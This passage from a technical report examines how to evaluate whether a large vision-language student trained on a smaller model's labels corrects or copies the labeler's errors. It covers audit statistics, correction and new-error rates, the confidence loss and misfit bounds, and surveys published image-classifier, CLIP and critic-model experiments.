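Kappa can be misleadingly low when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 claims. Both reject the same 30, each rejects 30 more that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 910. They agree on 94% of the claims, but chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement, so κ is only 0.47. Another statistic, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for the same data. When the two differ this much, the evaluator should report both, along with the fact that the annotators agreed on only 30 of the 90 claims that either of them rejected. *CrossHallu* reports 0.82 for both statistics, which indicates that the rarity of one label wasn't distorting its result.

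The overlap between the annotators also gives an estimate of how many errors both of them missed. Suppose the third person confirms all 90 rejected claims as errors. Each annotator found 60 of these errors, and 30 were found by both, which suggests that each annotator catches about half of all errors. The total would then be about 60 × 60 / 30 = 120, so both annotators missed about 30. This is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and an error that one person misses is often missed by the other too. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

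The evaluator should make this estimate separately for the student and the labeler. If the annotators caught about half of the labeler's errors but only a third of the student's, part of the student's apparent lead comes from errors they missed.

### Reporting and cost

For each model, the report should give the share of claims that are wrong, the share of responses with at least one wrong claim, and the share of expected details that the responses leave out. The share of wrong claims shows partial improvements that the share of responses with errors hides, and the share of missing details shows whether the student improved by saying less. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole images, as in the bootstrap for PGR. A breakdown by error type is useful but deserves less weight than the overall rate, since annotators agree less about types.

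An audit like this is affordable. With 295 images, two models, ten claims per response and two annotators, it requires 11,800 judgements. At about 12 seconds each, roughly what participants took per sentence in the blinded test by Pang and colleagues, that is 39 hours of work, or about €600 at the €15 an hour that Mickus and colleagues paid. Annotators who zoom in and check carefully might need three times as long, and auditing all four models would double the total.

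## Has the student corrected the labeler's mistakes or copied them?

An audit that covers the same images for every model also shows which errors the student shares with its labeler. The PGR doesn't show this, because a student that keeps most of the labeler's mistakes can score the same as one that fixes most of them but makes new ones. Better labels would help the first student more, since the second student's errors are mostly its own.

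### Splitting the test by the labeler's answers

To separate the two cases, the evaluator has the labeler and the student answer the same test items and sorts the items by whether the labeler was right. Three rates then describe the result:

- a is the labeler's accuracy.
- c is the correction rate, the share of the labeler's wrong answers on which the student is right.
- b is the new-error rate, the share of the labeler's right answers on which the student is wrong.

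The student's gain over its labeler is

gain = (1 − a)c − ab

If the labeler's accuracy is a = 0.80, and the student corrects a fraction c = 0.40 of the labeler's mistakes but gets a fraction b = 0.05 of its correct answers wrong, corrections add 0.20 × 0.40 = 8 points and new errors subtract 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 points. The student therefore gains 4 points over the labeler. The new errors cancel half the benefit of the corrections, despite their much lower rate, because the labeler is right four times as often as it is wrong. In general, the student gains only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 4 for a labeler with 80% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%.

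Very different students can have the same gain. The table shows three such students on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 200 of which the labeler gets wrong.

| c | b | Labeler's errors corrected | Errors shared with labeler | New errors | Student accuracy | Agreement with labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 40 | 160 | 0 | 84% | 96% |
| 40% | 5% | 80 | 120 | 40 | 84% | 88% |
| 80% | 15% | 160 | 40 | 120 | 84% | 72% |

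Only the items that the labeler gets wrong can be used to estimate the correction rate c. With 200 of them, a correction rate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the labeler were right on 95% of all the items, it would get only 50 wrong, and the standard error would be about 7 points.

Mistakes in the reference answers can also look like copying. Suppose the reference is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 items and both models are right on them. The evaluator would count those 30 as errors the student shares with its labeler, and the true correction rate in the second row would be 80/170, or 47%. A person should recheck every item on which either model disagrees with the reference.

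### What the student would have done anyway

The student may share an error with its labeler without having copied it. In the example of the cat under the table, the labeler and the trained student both put the cat on the table, but so did the untuned student.

The evaluator therefore needs the untuned student's answers to the same items. Suppose they look like this:

| | Labeler right (800 items) | Labeler wrong (200 items) | Accuracy |
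|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned student right | 680 | 100 | 78% |
| Trained student right | 760 | 80 | 84% |

Training on the labels raised the student's accuracy by 6 points, and the student now beats its labeler by 4 points. However, its correction rate fell from 50% to 40%. The student gained 80 right answers where the labeler was right and lost 20 where the labeler was wrong.

The clearest sign of copying is an item that the untuned student got right but the trained student gets wrong in the same way as the labeler. Some answers will change by chance in any training run, so the evaluator should count the same kind of change in the ceiling model. That model is trained on correct labels, so the labeler's mistakes can't have caused the changes counted there.

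### Matching errors in captions

A caption has no fixed list of items, so the evaluator has to build one. For objects, this takes three steps:

1. List every object that any of the models mentions in its caption of an image.
2. Merge different names for the same thing, such as "mug" and "cup", and check each object against the image.
3. For each object that the labeler hallucinated, record which of the other models hallucinated it in the same image.

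Error agreement between the labeler and another model is the share of the labeler's hallucinated objects that the other model also mentions. We can't count the hallucinated objects it doesn't mention as corrections, because any caption leaves out most objects.

Comparing error agreement before and after training is more informative. Suppose the labeler hallucinates 400 objects in 1,000 photographs. The untuned student mentions 60 of them, the ceiling model 50 and the trained student 140. Training on the labeler's captions has added 80 shared errors, a fifth of all the labeler's hallucinations. The student's total could still fall, say from 300 hallucinated objects to 260, if training also removed 120 of its other errors, so its hallucination rate alone would not reveal the copying.

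Attributes and positions need a stricter match. If the labeler calls a red mug blue and the student calls it green, the student is wrong but hasn't copied the labeler, so only the same wrong value should count as a shared error. The gain formula still works, but b and c are no longer enough to calculate how often the models agree.

Because captions vary between attempts, each model should write several for every image, and the evaluator should compare how often each error appears. Asking the models yes-or-no questions about the labeler's hallucinated objects would be simpler but would miss some of the copying. Wang and Lai found that models often reject their own hallucinated objects when asked about them.

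When the labeler provides preference labels, the student can copy only its mistakes in judging claims. To check for this, the evaluator can have the labeler judge claims about the test images. If the student has copied the labeler's mistakes, it will make more of the false claims that the labeler accepts, and fewer of the true claims that the labeler rejects, than it did before training.

### How much text models copy

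Burns and colleagues measured how often their text students gave the same answer as their labelers on test items. With ordinary training, agreement was high on every task and at every model size, and often noticeably higher than the labeler's own accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, agreement minus the labeler's accuracy equals the share of items where both are wrong minus the share where only the student is wrong. (In the 4-point example, agreement is 88% and the labeler's accuracy is 80%, and the 8-point difference is 12 points of shared errors minus 4 points of new ones.) So on the language tasks, which were all yes-or-no, students with ordinary training shared more errors with their labelers than they added.

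Larger students agreed with their labelers less, especially on the items the labeler got wrong. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels, and its training rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when training data is limited. Lower agreement didn't always come with a higher PGR. On chess, PGR fell as student size increased.

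The result depends on the labeler's errors being hard to copy. In another test, Burns and colleagues added the labeler's answer to every prompt as an opinion, so the student could match the labeler by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

Students also copy more as training goes on. When the labeler was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. Since no example had come up twice, the student was learning the labeler's pattern of errors rather than memorising individual examples. To estimate the effect, Burns and colleagues compared the student at the end of training with the best version of it, as judged by correct labels. The best version had a PGR about 15 percentage points higher on language tasks and 5 points higher on predicting human preferences.

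Longer training can push a student's accuracy below its labeler's. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the smallest GPT-2 model to label which of two responses was more harmless, then trained the larger GPT-2 models on those labels. The students' accuracy fell with more passes over the data, and the largest, GPT-2-XL, ended up below its labeler's 90.95%. Yao and colleagues also prove that the student's error can differ from the labeler's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models, so a student that fits its labels very closely can't be much better than its labeler.

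To look for overfitting, an evaluator can save checkpoints during training and measure b and error agreement for each one on a few hundred checked images. If error agreement keeps rising after b has stopped falling, further training is mostly teaching the student the labeler's mistakes.

A student that repeats the labeler's errors may still contain the right information. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the student, which suggests that a small number of correct labels could undo some of the copying.

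### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by letting the student rely partly on its own answers. They changed the target that the student trains toward:

target = (1 − α) × labeler's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. If the student's own answer gets a weight of α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes". With α = 0.75 the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly surer of "yes". They raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

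With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its labeler less, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a yes-or-no task means the student corrected more than half of the labeler's mistakes. The student also overfit less, so using correct labels to pick its best version added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 without the confidence loss. When the student was only a little larger than the labeler, though, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

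EleutherAI tried a version of the confidence loss with its 0.5B labeler and 8B student. This loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at a similar gap in size, so the two results don't conflict.

Removing suspect labels before training worked less well. Burns and colleagues kept only the labeler's most confident labels, which helped when the labels were around 60% accurate but not when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI used probes on the student's activations to find the labels that seemed most likely to be wrong and dropped about a tenth of the data, but the resulting students did worse than those trained on all the data.

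Applying the confidence loss to captions would take some work. The method rounds the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but not free text. It also reinforces anything the student is confident about, including its hallucinations. An evaluator who tries it on questions about objects should check whether b has risen along with c.

### Can disagreement measure the gain?

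A student that corrects its labeler has to disagree with it, and measuring disagreement takes no correct labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its labeler by at least the amount they disagree, which they call the misfit:

error(student, truth) ≤ error(labeler, truth) − error(student, labeler)

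Each error is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. If the labeler's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the labeler by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof represents the functions that the student could learn as a region of space, with the truth inside it and the labeler outside. Training moves the student to the point of the region closest to the labeler. If the region is convex, the lines from that point to the labeler and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

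It relies on four assumptions:

- The predictions are real numbers, and both training and testing use squared error.
- The student's possible functions form a convex set. This holds when training changes only the last linear layer.
- One of those functions gives the correct answer everywhere.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the labeler, as if it had unlimited data.

A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms to the right-hand side. These terms can matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from eight smaller models in turn. In all eight cases, the student's average error was higher than the simple inequality allows, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The inequality was still useful for ranking the labelers, since the one with the smallest difference between its own error and the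 misfit produced the best student.

That ranking requires the labeler's true error, which can't be measured without correct labels. The misfit alone also doesn't show whether the student is better or worse than its labeler. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model label data for the worse one, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its labeler.

On yes-or-no answers, disagreement is the corrections, (1 − a)c, plus the new errors, ab, while the gain is the corrections minus the new errors. In the 4-point example, the models disagree on 12% of the items. If the inequality applied, the gain would be at least 12 points, but it doesn't cover hard yes-or-no answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classifiers that output probabilities, where the gain is a reduction in cross-entropy loss and need not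 raise accuracy.

Later work removes some of the assumptions but still needs correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does not require a convex set or a student that can represent the truth. Its inequality applies to averages over training runs and guarantees a gain only if the misfit exceeds an extra term. One factor in that term is the student's distance from the truth, which the evaluator was trying to find out.

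In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example of two situations in which the labeler and the student behave identically but the correct answers differ. The misfit, which measures the disagreement between the two models, is 1 in both situations. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the labeler's in one and 3 lower in the other. However much unlabeled data a method uses, in at least one of these situations it will misidentify which model has the lower error at least half the time. The student can't represent the truth exactly in either situation. If it could, its gain over the labeler would equal the misfit.

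An evaluator can therefore use disagreement to find images worth checking, but not to show that the student has improved.

### Errors that both models are likely to make

Vision-language models tend to mention objects that usually appear with the ones in an image, even when those objects are absent. For example, a model shown a mug on a table may mention a plate that isn't there. Some of POPE's questions test for this error. Two models trained on similar images and captions will probably share many of these errors before either learns from the other.

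Such errors are probably also easy to copy, because the student can predict them from the rest of the scene. When Burns and colleagues trained text students on labels that were wrong for the longest prompts, the students overfitted to those errors much faster than to a real labeler's. A labeler that adds a plate to every table follows a similarly simple rule, so large students may copy its errors even though they tended not to copy real labelers' errors in the text experiments. The confidence loss may not help either, since the student may be just as confident that there is a plate.

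An evaluator can divide the labeler's hallucinated objects into those that often appear with the real objects in the image and those that rarely do. If training increases the student's agreement with the labeler's errors much more for the first group, the student has learned the labeler's habit of assuming that objects are present because they usually appear in that kind of scene. Photographs that break the usual pattern, such as a laid table without plates, make a harder test.

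Li and Cai provide a theoretical reason to expect this kind of error to survive. They study students that learn by squared error on a fixed representation, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. In the simplest case, the student's error is

error(student) = error with correct labels + the part of the labeler's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the labelers' errors that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full. A spurious correlation, such as "tables have plates", is easy to represent, so the student would inherit it. One two-dimensional example compares two cases that differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the labelers' error. The labelers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 6 when it can represent the larger part and 3 when it can't.

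The most accurate labeler isn't always the best to learn from. In a simulation where the labelers' errors were strongly structured, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and it assumes a linear learner, which doesn't hold when fine-tuning a whole vision-language model.

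A developer with several small labelers to choose from can train a student on a sample of each one's labels and compare the students on checked images. In simulations by Li and Cai, about 100 correct labels were enough to tell reliably whether each student beat its labeler when the candidates were near-duplicates. When the candidates were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for two to 749 for 256.

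## What have experiments with vision models found?

Most experiments with weak labelers and images use classifiers, which pick one category from a fixed list. In these experiments, students usually beat their labelers but fall short of the ceiling. Researchers have published much less on students that write text. The studies closest to having a small vision-language model label training data for a large one omit the comparisons needed to show what the small model's labels contributed.

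### Image classifiers

Burns and colleagues ran one image experiment alongside their text ones. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled photographs from ImageNet, sorting them into 1,000 categories. The students were two networks that had learned from images without category labels, through a method called DINO. Burns and colleagues froze each network, trained a linear classifier on top of it with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on 10,000 others.

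| Student | AlexNet's accuracy (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

The ViT student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. AlexNet, the weaker model, is less accurate than ResNet-50 but has more than twice as many parameters, about 60 million.

In one respect this is a cleaner test than the text experiments, because the DINO networks were pretrained without category labels, while the text students' pretraining data may have included similar questions and answers. But there is no untuned student to compare with, since a network without a trained classifier can't name categories. Burns and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 classifier for 20 passes over the data and the ViT classifier for 5, and they don't explain why. If they chose these numbers by looking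 at accuracy on correct labels, both PGRs are somewhat too high.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested many more pairs of image models in *Vision Superalignment*. When the students trained only on the labeler's output, all seven scored between the labeler and the ceiling. In their abstract, they claim that the method beats fine-tuning the strong model on the whole labeled dataset, which would mean a PGR above 1, but those students also trained on the correct labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the seven students trained only on the labeler's output. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 categories, and iNaturalist is a set of photographs of species.

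| Task, labeler and student | Labeler | Student, labeler's output only | Ceiling | PGR | Student, labeler's output plus correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 to ResNet50 | 66.85 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 0.58 | 80.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 to WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 0.89 | 78.55 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 to ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 0.68 | 83.86 |
| iNaturalist, weaker model to ViT-B | 67.42 | 71.99 | 75.28 | 0.58 | 76.03 |

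The last column instead shows how much a weak model's output helps when correct labels are already available. In these four cases, adding it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points. But with ordinary distillation, which trains the student to match the labeler's probabilities, adding MobileNet-V2's output to the correct labels lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%.

Two features of the CIFAR-100 experiments probably make the PGRs higher than an evaluator should expect elsewhere. First, Guo and colleagues follow the usual practice in distillation studies and have the labeler label the same images it trained on, so the labels are probably better than the labeler's test scores suggest. Second, the students started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge for the labels to bring out. They beat their labelers because their network designs were better, which is a different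 mechanism from the one Burns and colleagues propose for pretrained models.

The students in the table used a variant of the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues set the weight on the student's own answer by hand, while Guo and colleagues calculate it for each image. If p_own is the probability the student gives to its own first choice and p_lab is the probability it gives to the labeler's choice, their formula (before any adjustment of temperature, which softens the probabilities) simplifies to

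weight on the student's own answer = p_lab / (p_lab + p_own)

When the two models choose the same category, the student's answer gets a weight of 0.5. When the student gives 0.8 to its own choice and 0.1 to the labeler's, its answer gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. So the student's answer never gets more than half the weight, and it gets the least when the student is surest that the labeler is wrong. This seems to reverse the stated aim of letting the student prefer its own prediction when it is confident. With only the labeler's output to learn from, students trained this way did slightly better than students trained with a fixed weight, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

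### CLIP as the student

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. It can't write a description, but many vision-language models use it as their encoder, so it is closer to the models this report covers. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used small image classifiers to label CLIP's training data from DomainNet, which has 345 object categories in six visual styles.

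They compared several ways of training CLIP on the labels. The plain method trains a new linear classifier on the labeler's top choice for each image. Their own method, class prototype learning (CPL), keeps one vector per category and assigns each image to the category with the closest vector. Each vector starts as CLIP's representation of "a photo of a" followed by the category name, and training adjusts the vectors so that CLIP's predicted probabilities better match the labeler's. The ratios below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

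| Style | Labeler (%) | Plain student (%) | CPL student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR, plain | PGR, CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 66.97 | 73.10 | 74.27 | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 30.55 | 46.14 | 50.84 | −0.06 | 0.75 |
| Paintings | 67.90 | 64.90 | 71.80 | 72.24 | −0.69 | 0.90 |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 45.59 | 47.96 | 49.92 | −0.34 | 0.39 |
| Photographs | 85.10 | 82.69 | 85.41 | 85.34 | −10.04 | 1.29 |
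| Sketches | 52.26 | 55.28 | 64.01 | 66.64 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

The plain student scored below its labeler on five of the six styles. The ratios for photographs mean little because the ceiling is only 0.24 points above the labeler. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators gives a ratio of −0.10 for the plain student and 0.78 for CPL.

The plain student did better on OfficeHome, a smaller set of pictures of everyday objects, where it beat its labeler in all four styles, with PGRs from 0.30 to 0.65. Students trained with the confidence loss did badly where the labeler or CLIP was weak. With a linear classifier, they scored 18.37% on infographics and 30.59% on quick drawings, far below the labeler on both.

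The comparison does not include the untuned student. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with the category names, and CPL starts from there. A student that started out accurate and changed little in training would score well whatever the labels were. Two of the results fit that explanation. In a separate test on clip art, Li and colleagues tried five labelers with accuracies from 51% to 69%, and the CPL students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. Plain distillation beat CPL only on quick drawings, a style on which they note that CLIP itself is weak. Alternatively, each category's vector may average over so many images that the labeler's errors cancel out. Scoring CLIP with its starting vectors would separate the two explanations and take almost no computation.

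Li and colleagues trained the student on 64% of their test images and kept a fifth apart, but they describe testing it on the whole set. This may be a mistake in the description. If they did test on the whole set, the scores of the students and the ceiling are inflated.

Other work on CLIP-style models relies less on direct labeling. *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extracts once what a weaker model learned during its adaptation and passes it to stronger models, so developers don't have to retrain each new model from scratch.

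### What the student may fail to inherit

An accurate student can still lack other properties that its labeler has. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial robustness, a model's ability to answer correctly when someone has slightly altered an image to mislead it. They report that ordinary weak-to-strong training passes on the labeler's knowledge of normal images but typically not its robustness. They attribute this to the training data, which contain no altered images for the student to learn from. They propose reweighting and refining the labeler's guidance.

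*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training on weak labels often leaves the student worse than its labelers when the data change. A student that outperforms its labeler on web photographs may therefore do worse than the labeler on X-rays.

### Small models teaching a model that writes

In *WISE*, by Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), the student is Qwen2-VL-7B, a true vision-language model, and the small model is usually a version of CLIP with about 5% as many parameters. The student learns to name the category of an object and to explain the choice by its visible attributes. The training explanations are built as follows:

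1. CLIP scores each training image against a list of attributes, such as feather colours.
2. Human attribute labels, where a dataset has them, say which attributes are present. The method then drops those that CLIP's scores suggest are hard to see.
3. Decision trees pick a short sequence of attributes that separates the image's category from the others. Present attributes come first. If they don't settle the matter, absent attributes rule out the remaining categories.
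4. A template turns the sequence into an explanation.

The student first trains on questions about single attributes, then on the explanations. Jiang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets covering subjects such as birds, skin diseases, animals and vehicles. They measured how often it named the right category and how often the attributes in its explanations matched expert labels.

| Model | Category accuracy (%) | Correct attribute claims (%) |
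|---|---|---|
| CLIP with naive Bayes (small) | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| CLIP with decision trees (small) | 41.9 | 79.6 |
| Untuned student, asked to explain | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Student trained on correct categories only | 82.0 | not measured |
| Student trained on the explanations | 82.7 | 87.8 |

The student ends up ahead of all its small supervisors on both measures. But nearly all of the improvement in category accuracy comes from correct labels. Training on correct categories alone raised it to 82.0%, and the explanations added 0.7 points. (The small models also had an easier task, because they chose from a list while the student had to name the category unprompted.)

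The attribute score tests single claims about the image, but it is weaker evidence than this suggests because the training used human attribute labels from all eight datasets. The score also measures only precision. The student mentions about eight attributes per image from lists that average 93, so it can score well by mentioning only attributes that are easy to see.

The small model contributed mostly by filtering the student's training explanations. On the bird dataset, 65.0% of the student's attribute claims were correct when CLIP had removed hard-to-see attributes from those explanations, compared with 32.7% when it had not. Jiang and colleagues also tried two datasets without human attribute labels, so the small model had to supply them. Accuracy did not clearly change, going from 94.19% to 93.87% on pet breeds and from 98.72% to 98.88% on flowers.

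*Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model's labels to train a larger one to read charts. The labeler is a parser that turns a chart into a table, and parsers of its type have 200 to 280 million parameters. The student is an 11B Llama vision-language model, roughly 40 to 55 times larger. During training, the student also predicts the table, and the loss penalises differences from the parser's table only in cells where the parser is at least 80% confident.

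Adding this loss raised the student's accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from 76.4% to 78.1%. Parsers of the same type score between 64% and 66% on ChartQA. The student was also trained on correct answers to the questions, so the 1.7 points are what the parser's labels added beyond those answers. In the full system, which has two other new components, the parser's labels added 1.55 points at the best weight. At about three times that weight, they made the student perform worse than it did without them. Soarez and colleagues don't report how accurately the student reads individual cells, so the experiment can't show whether the student reads charts better than the parser. The gains are small and come from a single preprint, so they call for some caution.

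### Small judges for large students

Preference labels are the more promising option for a small labeler. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 7B and 72B vision-language models to judge responses and used these critics to improve other models. The model being improved, called the student, generates five responses to each prompt. The critic compares every pair of responses in both orders, and the responses with the highest and lowest total scores become a preference pair. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, and the process runs three times.

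Xiong and colleagues' main comparison pairs a 7B critic with a 7B student and a 72B critic with a 72B student, so it omits the most relevant combination here, a small critic with a larger student. However, one arm of the 72B experiment takes its preferences from the reward model of LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project that trained on human preferences. Xiong and colleagues don't state the reward model's size, but LLaVA-RLHF worked with 7B and 13B models, so the student was probably at least five times larger.

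| Benchmark | Untuned 72B student | Trained with the LLaVA-RLHF reward model | Trained with the 72B critic | Smaller judge's gain as a share of the critic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 93.5 | 103.2 | 104.4 | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 72.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 0.82 |
| WildVision-Bench | 51.7 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 0.74 |
| LiveBench | 81.5 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 0.67 |
| Video captioning | 3.60 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.96 |
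| MMHal-Bench | 3.61 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 0.38 |

The first four benchmarks measure the general quality of answers about images. The smaller judge produced most of the gain on these and on video captioning, but it raised the average score on MMHal-Bench, the only hallucination benchmark, by only 0.06. That could easily be noise, since the benchmark has 96 questions. Even the 72B critic raised the score by only 0.16.

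None of these figures is a PGR. The labeler is a reward model, which outputs a score and can't answer the benchmark's questions, so it has no benchmark result to compare with. Human preferences for the same responses, which would give a ceiling, are also missing.

In one arm of the 7B experiment, the student's own starting model acted as the judge. The student's MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.19 to 3.79, compared with 3.91 when the trained 7B critic was the judge. Five sixths of the improvement with the critic therefore needed no separate labeler. The main comparison has no such arm for the 72B student, so we can't tell whether judging its own responses would have helped it as much as the smaller model's judgments did.

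A 7B critic would probably be an adequate judge for a 72B student. On 2,000 pairs of responses that people had ranked, excluding ties, the 7B critic agreed with people 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the 72B critic and 70.8% for the ordinary 72B model. On a benchmark whose prompts were not part of the critics' training, the 7B critic scored 68.9% and the ordinary 72B model 70.1%. By these measures, specialised training makes up for roughly a tenfold difference in size.

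A judge model's labeling criteria may matter more than its size. Xiong and colleagues compared methods on the same student, LLaVA 1.5 7B. Their critic, which ranks responses by overall quality, raised the student's MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 2.07. RLAIF-V, which uses a larger labeler that checks each claim, raised it to 3.04. The methods used different numbers of prompts, and RLAIF-V's student scored lower on some general tests, falling from 31.1 to 26.7 on MM-Vet, which combines recognition, reading and reasoning. Still, the results favor having the small model check claims if the goal is to reduce hallucinations.

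*Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) is a second likely case of a small judge and a larger student, although its task is mathematical reasoning about images. The reward model has 7 billion parameters, and the reasoning model R1V2, also from the Chinese AI developer Skywork, has 38 billion. Preference data from the reward model, one of several preference signals used in training, raised the score of R1V2's base model from 69.2% to 73.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images. This gain shows that a smaller judge can help a larger model reason, but not whether the larger model then describes images more accurately.

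### Which arms the studies include

The table lists the arms in the comparisons above. "Labeler's output only" means that the student trained without correct labels for the task.

| Study | Labeler and student | Labeler's own score | Untuned student | Labeler's output only | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | AlexNet to DINO networks | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | 0.42 and 0.58 |
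| Guo and colleagues | Smaller to larger image classifiers | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | Image classifiers to CLIP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.78 overall with CPL, −0.10 with plain training |
| Jiang and colleagues | CLIP-based classifiers to Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Can't be computed |
| Soarez and colleagues | Chart parser to 11B model | For similar parsers | No | No | No | Can't be computed |
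| Xiong and colleagues | LLaVA-RLHF reward model to 72B model | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | No | Can't be computed |
| *Skywork-VL Reward* | 7B reward model to R1V2's base model | Not applicable | Yes | One of several signals | No | Can't be computed |

PGR is available only for the image classifiers and CLIP. The two studies with a small judge and a large student lack a ceiling. None of the seven comparisons reports both an untuned student and a ceiling, so training gain recovered can't be computed for any of them. None has a shuffled-label arm either.

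### Why classification gains may not carry over to descriptions

On the bird dataset in *WISE*, the trained student was better than its labeler, a small decision-tree model, at naming species but worse at describing the birds. The student named the right species for 83.7% of the images, compared with 28.7% for the decision trees. But only 65.0% of the student's claims about the birds' attributes were correct, compared with 87.8% for the decision trees.

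Classifiers can also be trained on labels that carry more information than captions. In the CLIP experiments, the plain students were trained only on the labeler's top choice, while students trained by distillation used its probability for every category. With the same kind of linear classifier, the distilled students did better than the plain ones on all six styles, by 1.0 to 5.2 points, which put them above their labeler on five. Captions come without probabilities, so the plain students' poor results may better indicate what happens when a large model trains on a small model's captions.

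The labelers and students in the classification experiments also had little in common. AlexNet learned from category labels and the DINO networks from unlabeled images, so they are unlikely to have made the same kinds of errors. Burns and colleagues tested the opposite extreme with a text model. They built labelers that used only some of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce the labeler's answers exactly, and it improved very little on its labeler. Two vision-language models from the same family are closer to this case, so the smaller one's visual errors may be easy for the larger one to reproduce.

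Finally, descriptions can omit details and require the evaluator to choose a ceiling, and classification avoids both problems. To measure how much all these differences matter, an evaluator can have one small labeler give each photograph both a category for its main object and a full caption. If a student trained on both recovers much more of the gap on categories than on the claims in its captions, the classification results are too optimistic for that pair of models.

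## What happens as the student grows larger than the labeler?

A larger student usually knows more, so training on the labels can draw out more ability. Its ceiling is also higher, so it may recover a smaller share of the gap between the labeler's score and that ceiling, even as its own score improves. To measure the net effect, researchers train students of several sizes on labels from one small model. The most complete sweeps use text models, while the evidence for images comes mostly from comparisons between two or three model sizes.

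### PGR by student size

Burns and colleagues measured size by pretraining compute, the computation used to train a model before fine-tuning. Their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in compute. The effect of a larger student depended on the task.

On the language datasets, PGR rose with student size. It was above 20% even when a very small model labeled for a far larger one, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew while the labeler stayed the same. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but was near zero for the smallest labelers. On predicting which chatbot response people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were close in size.

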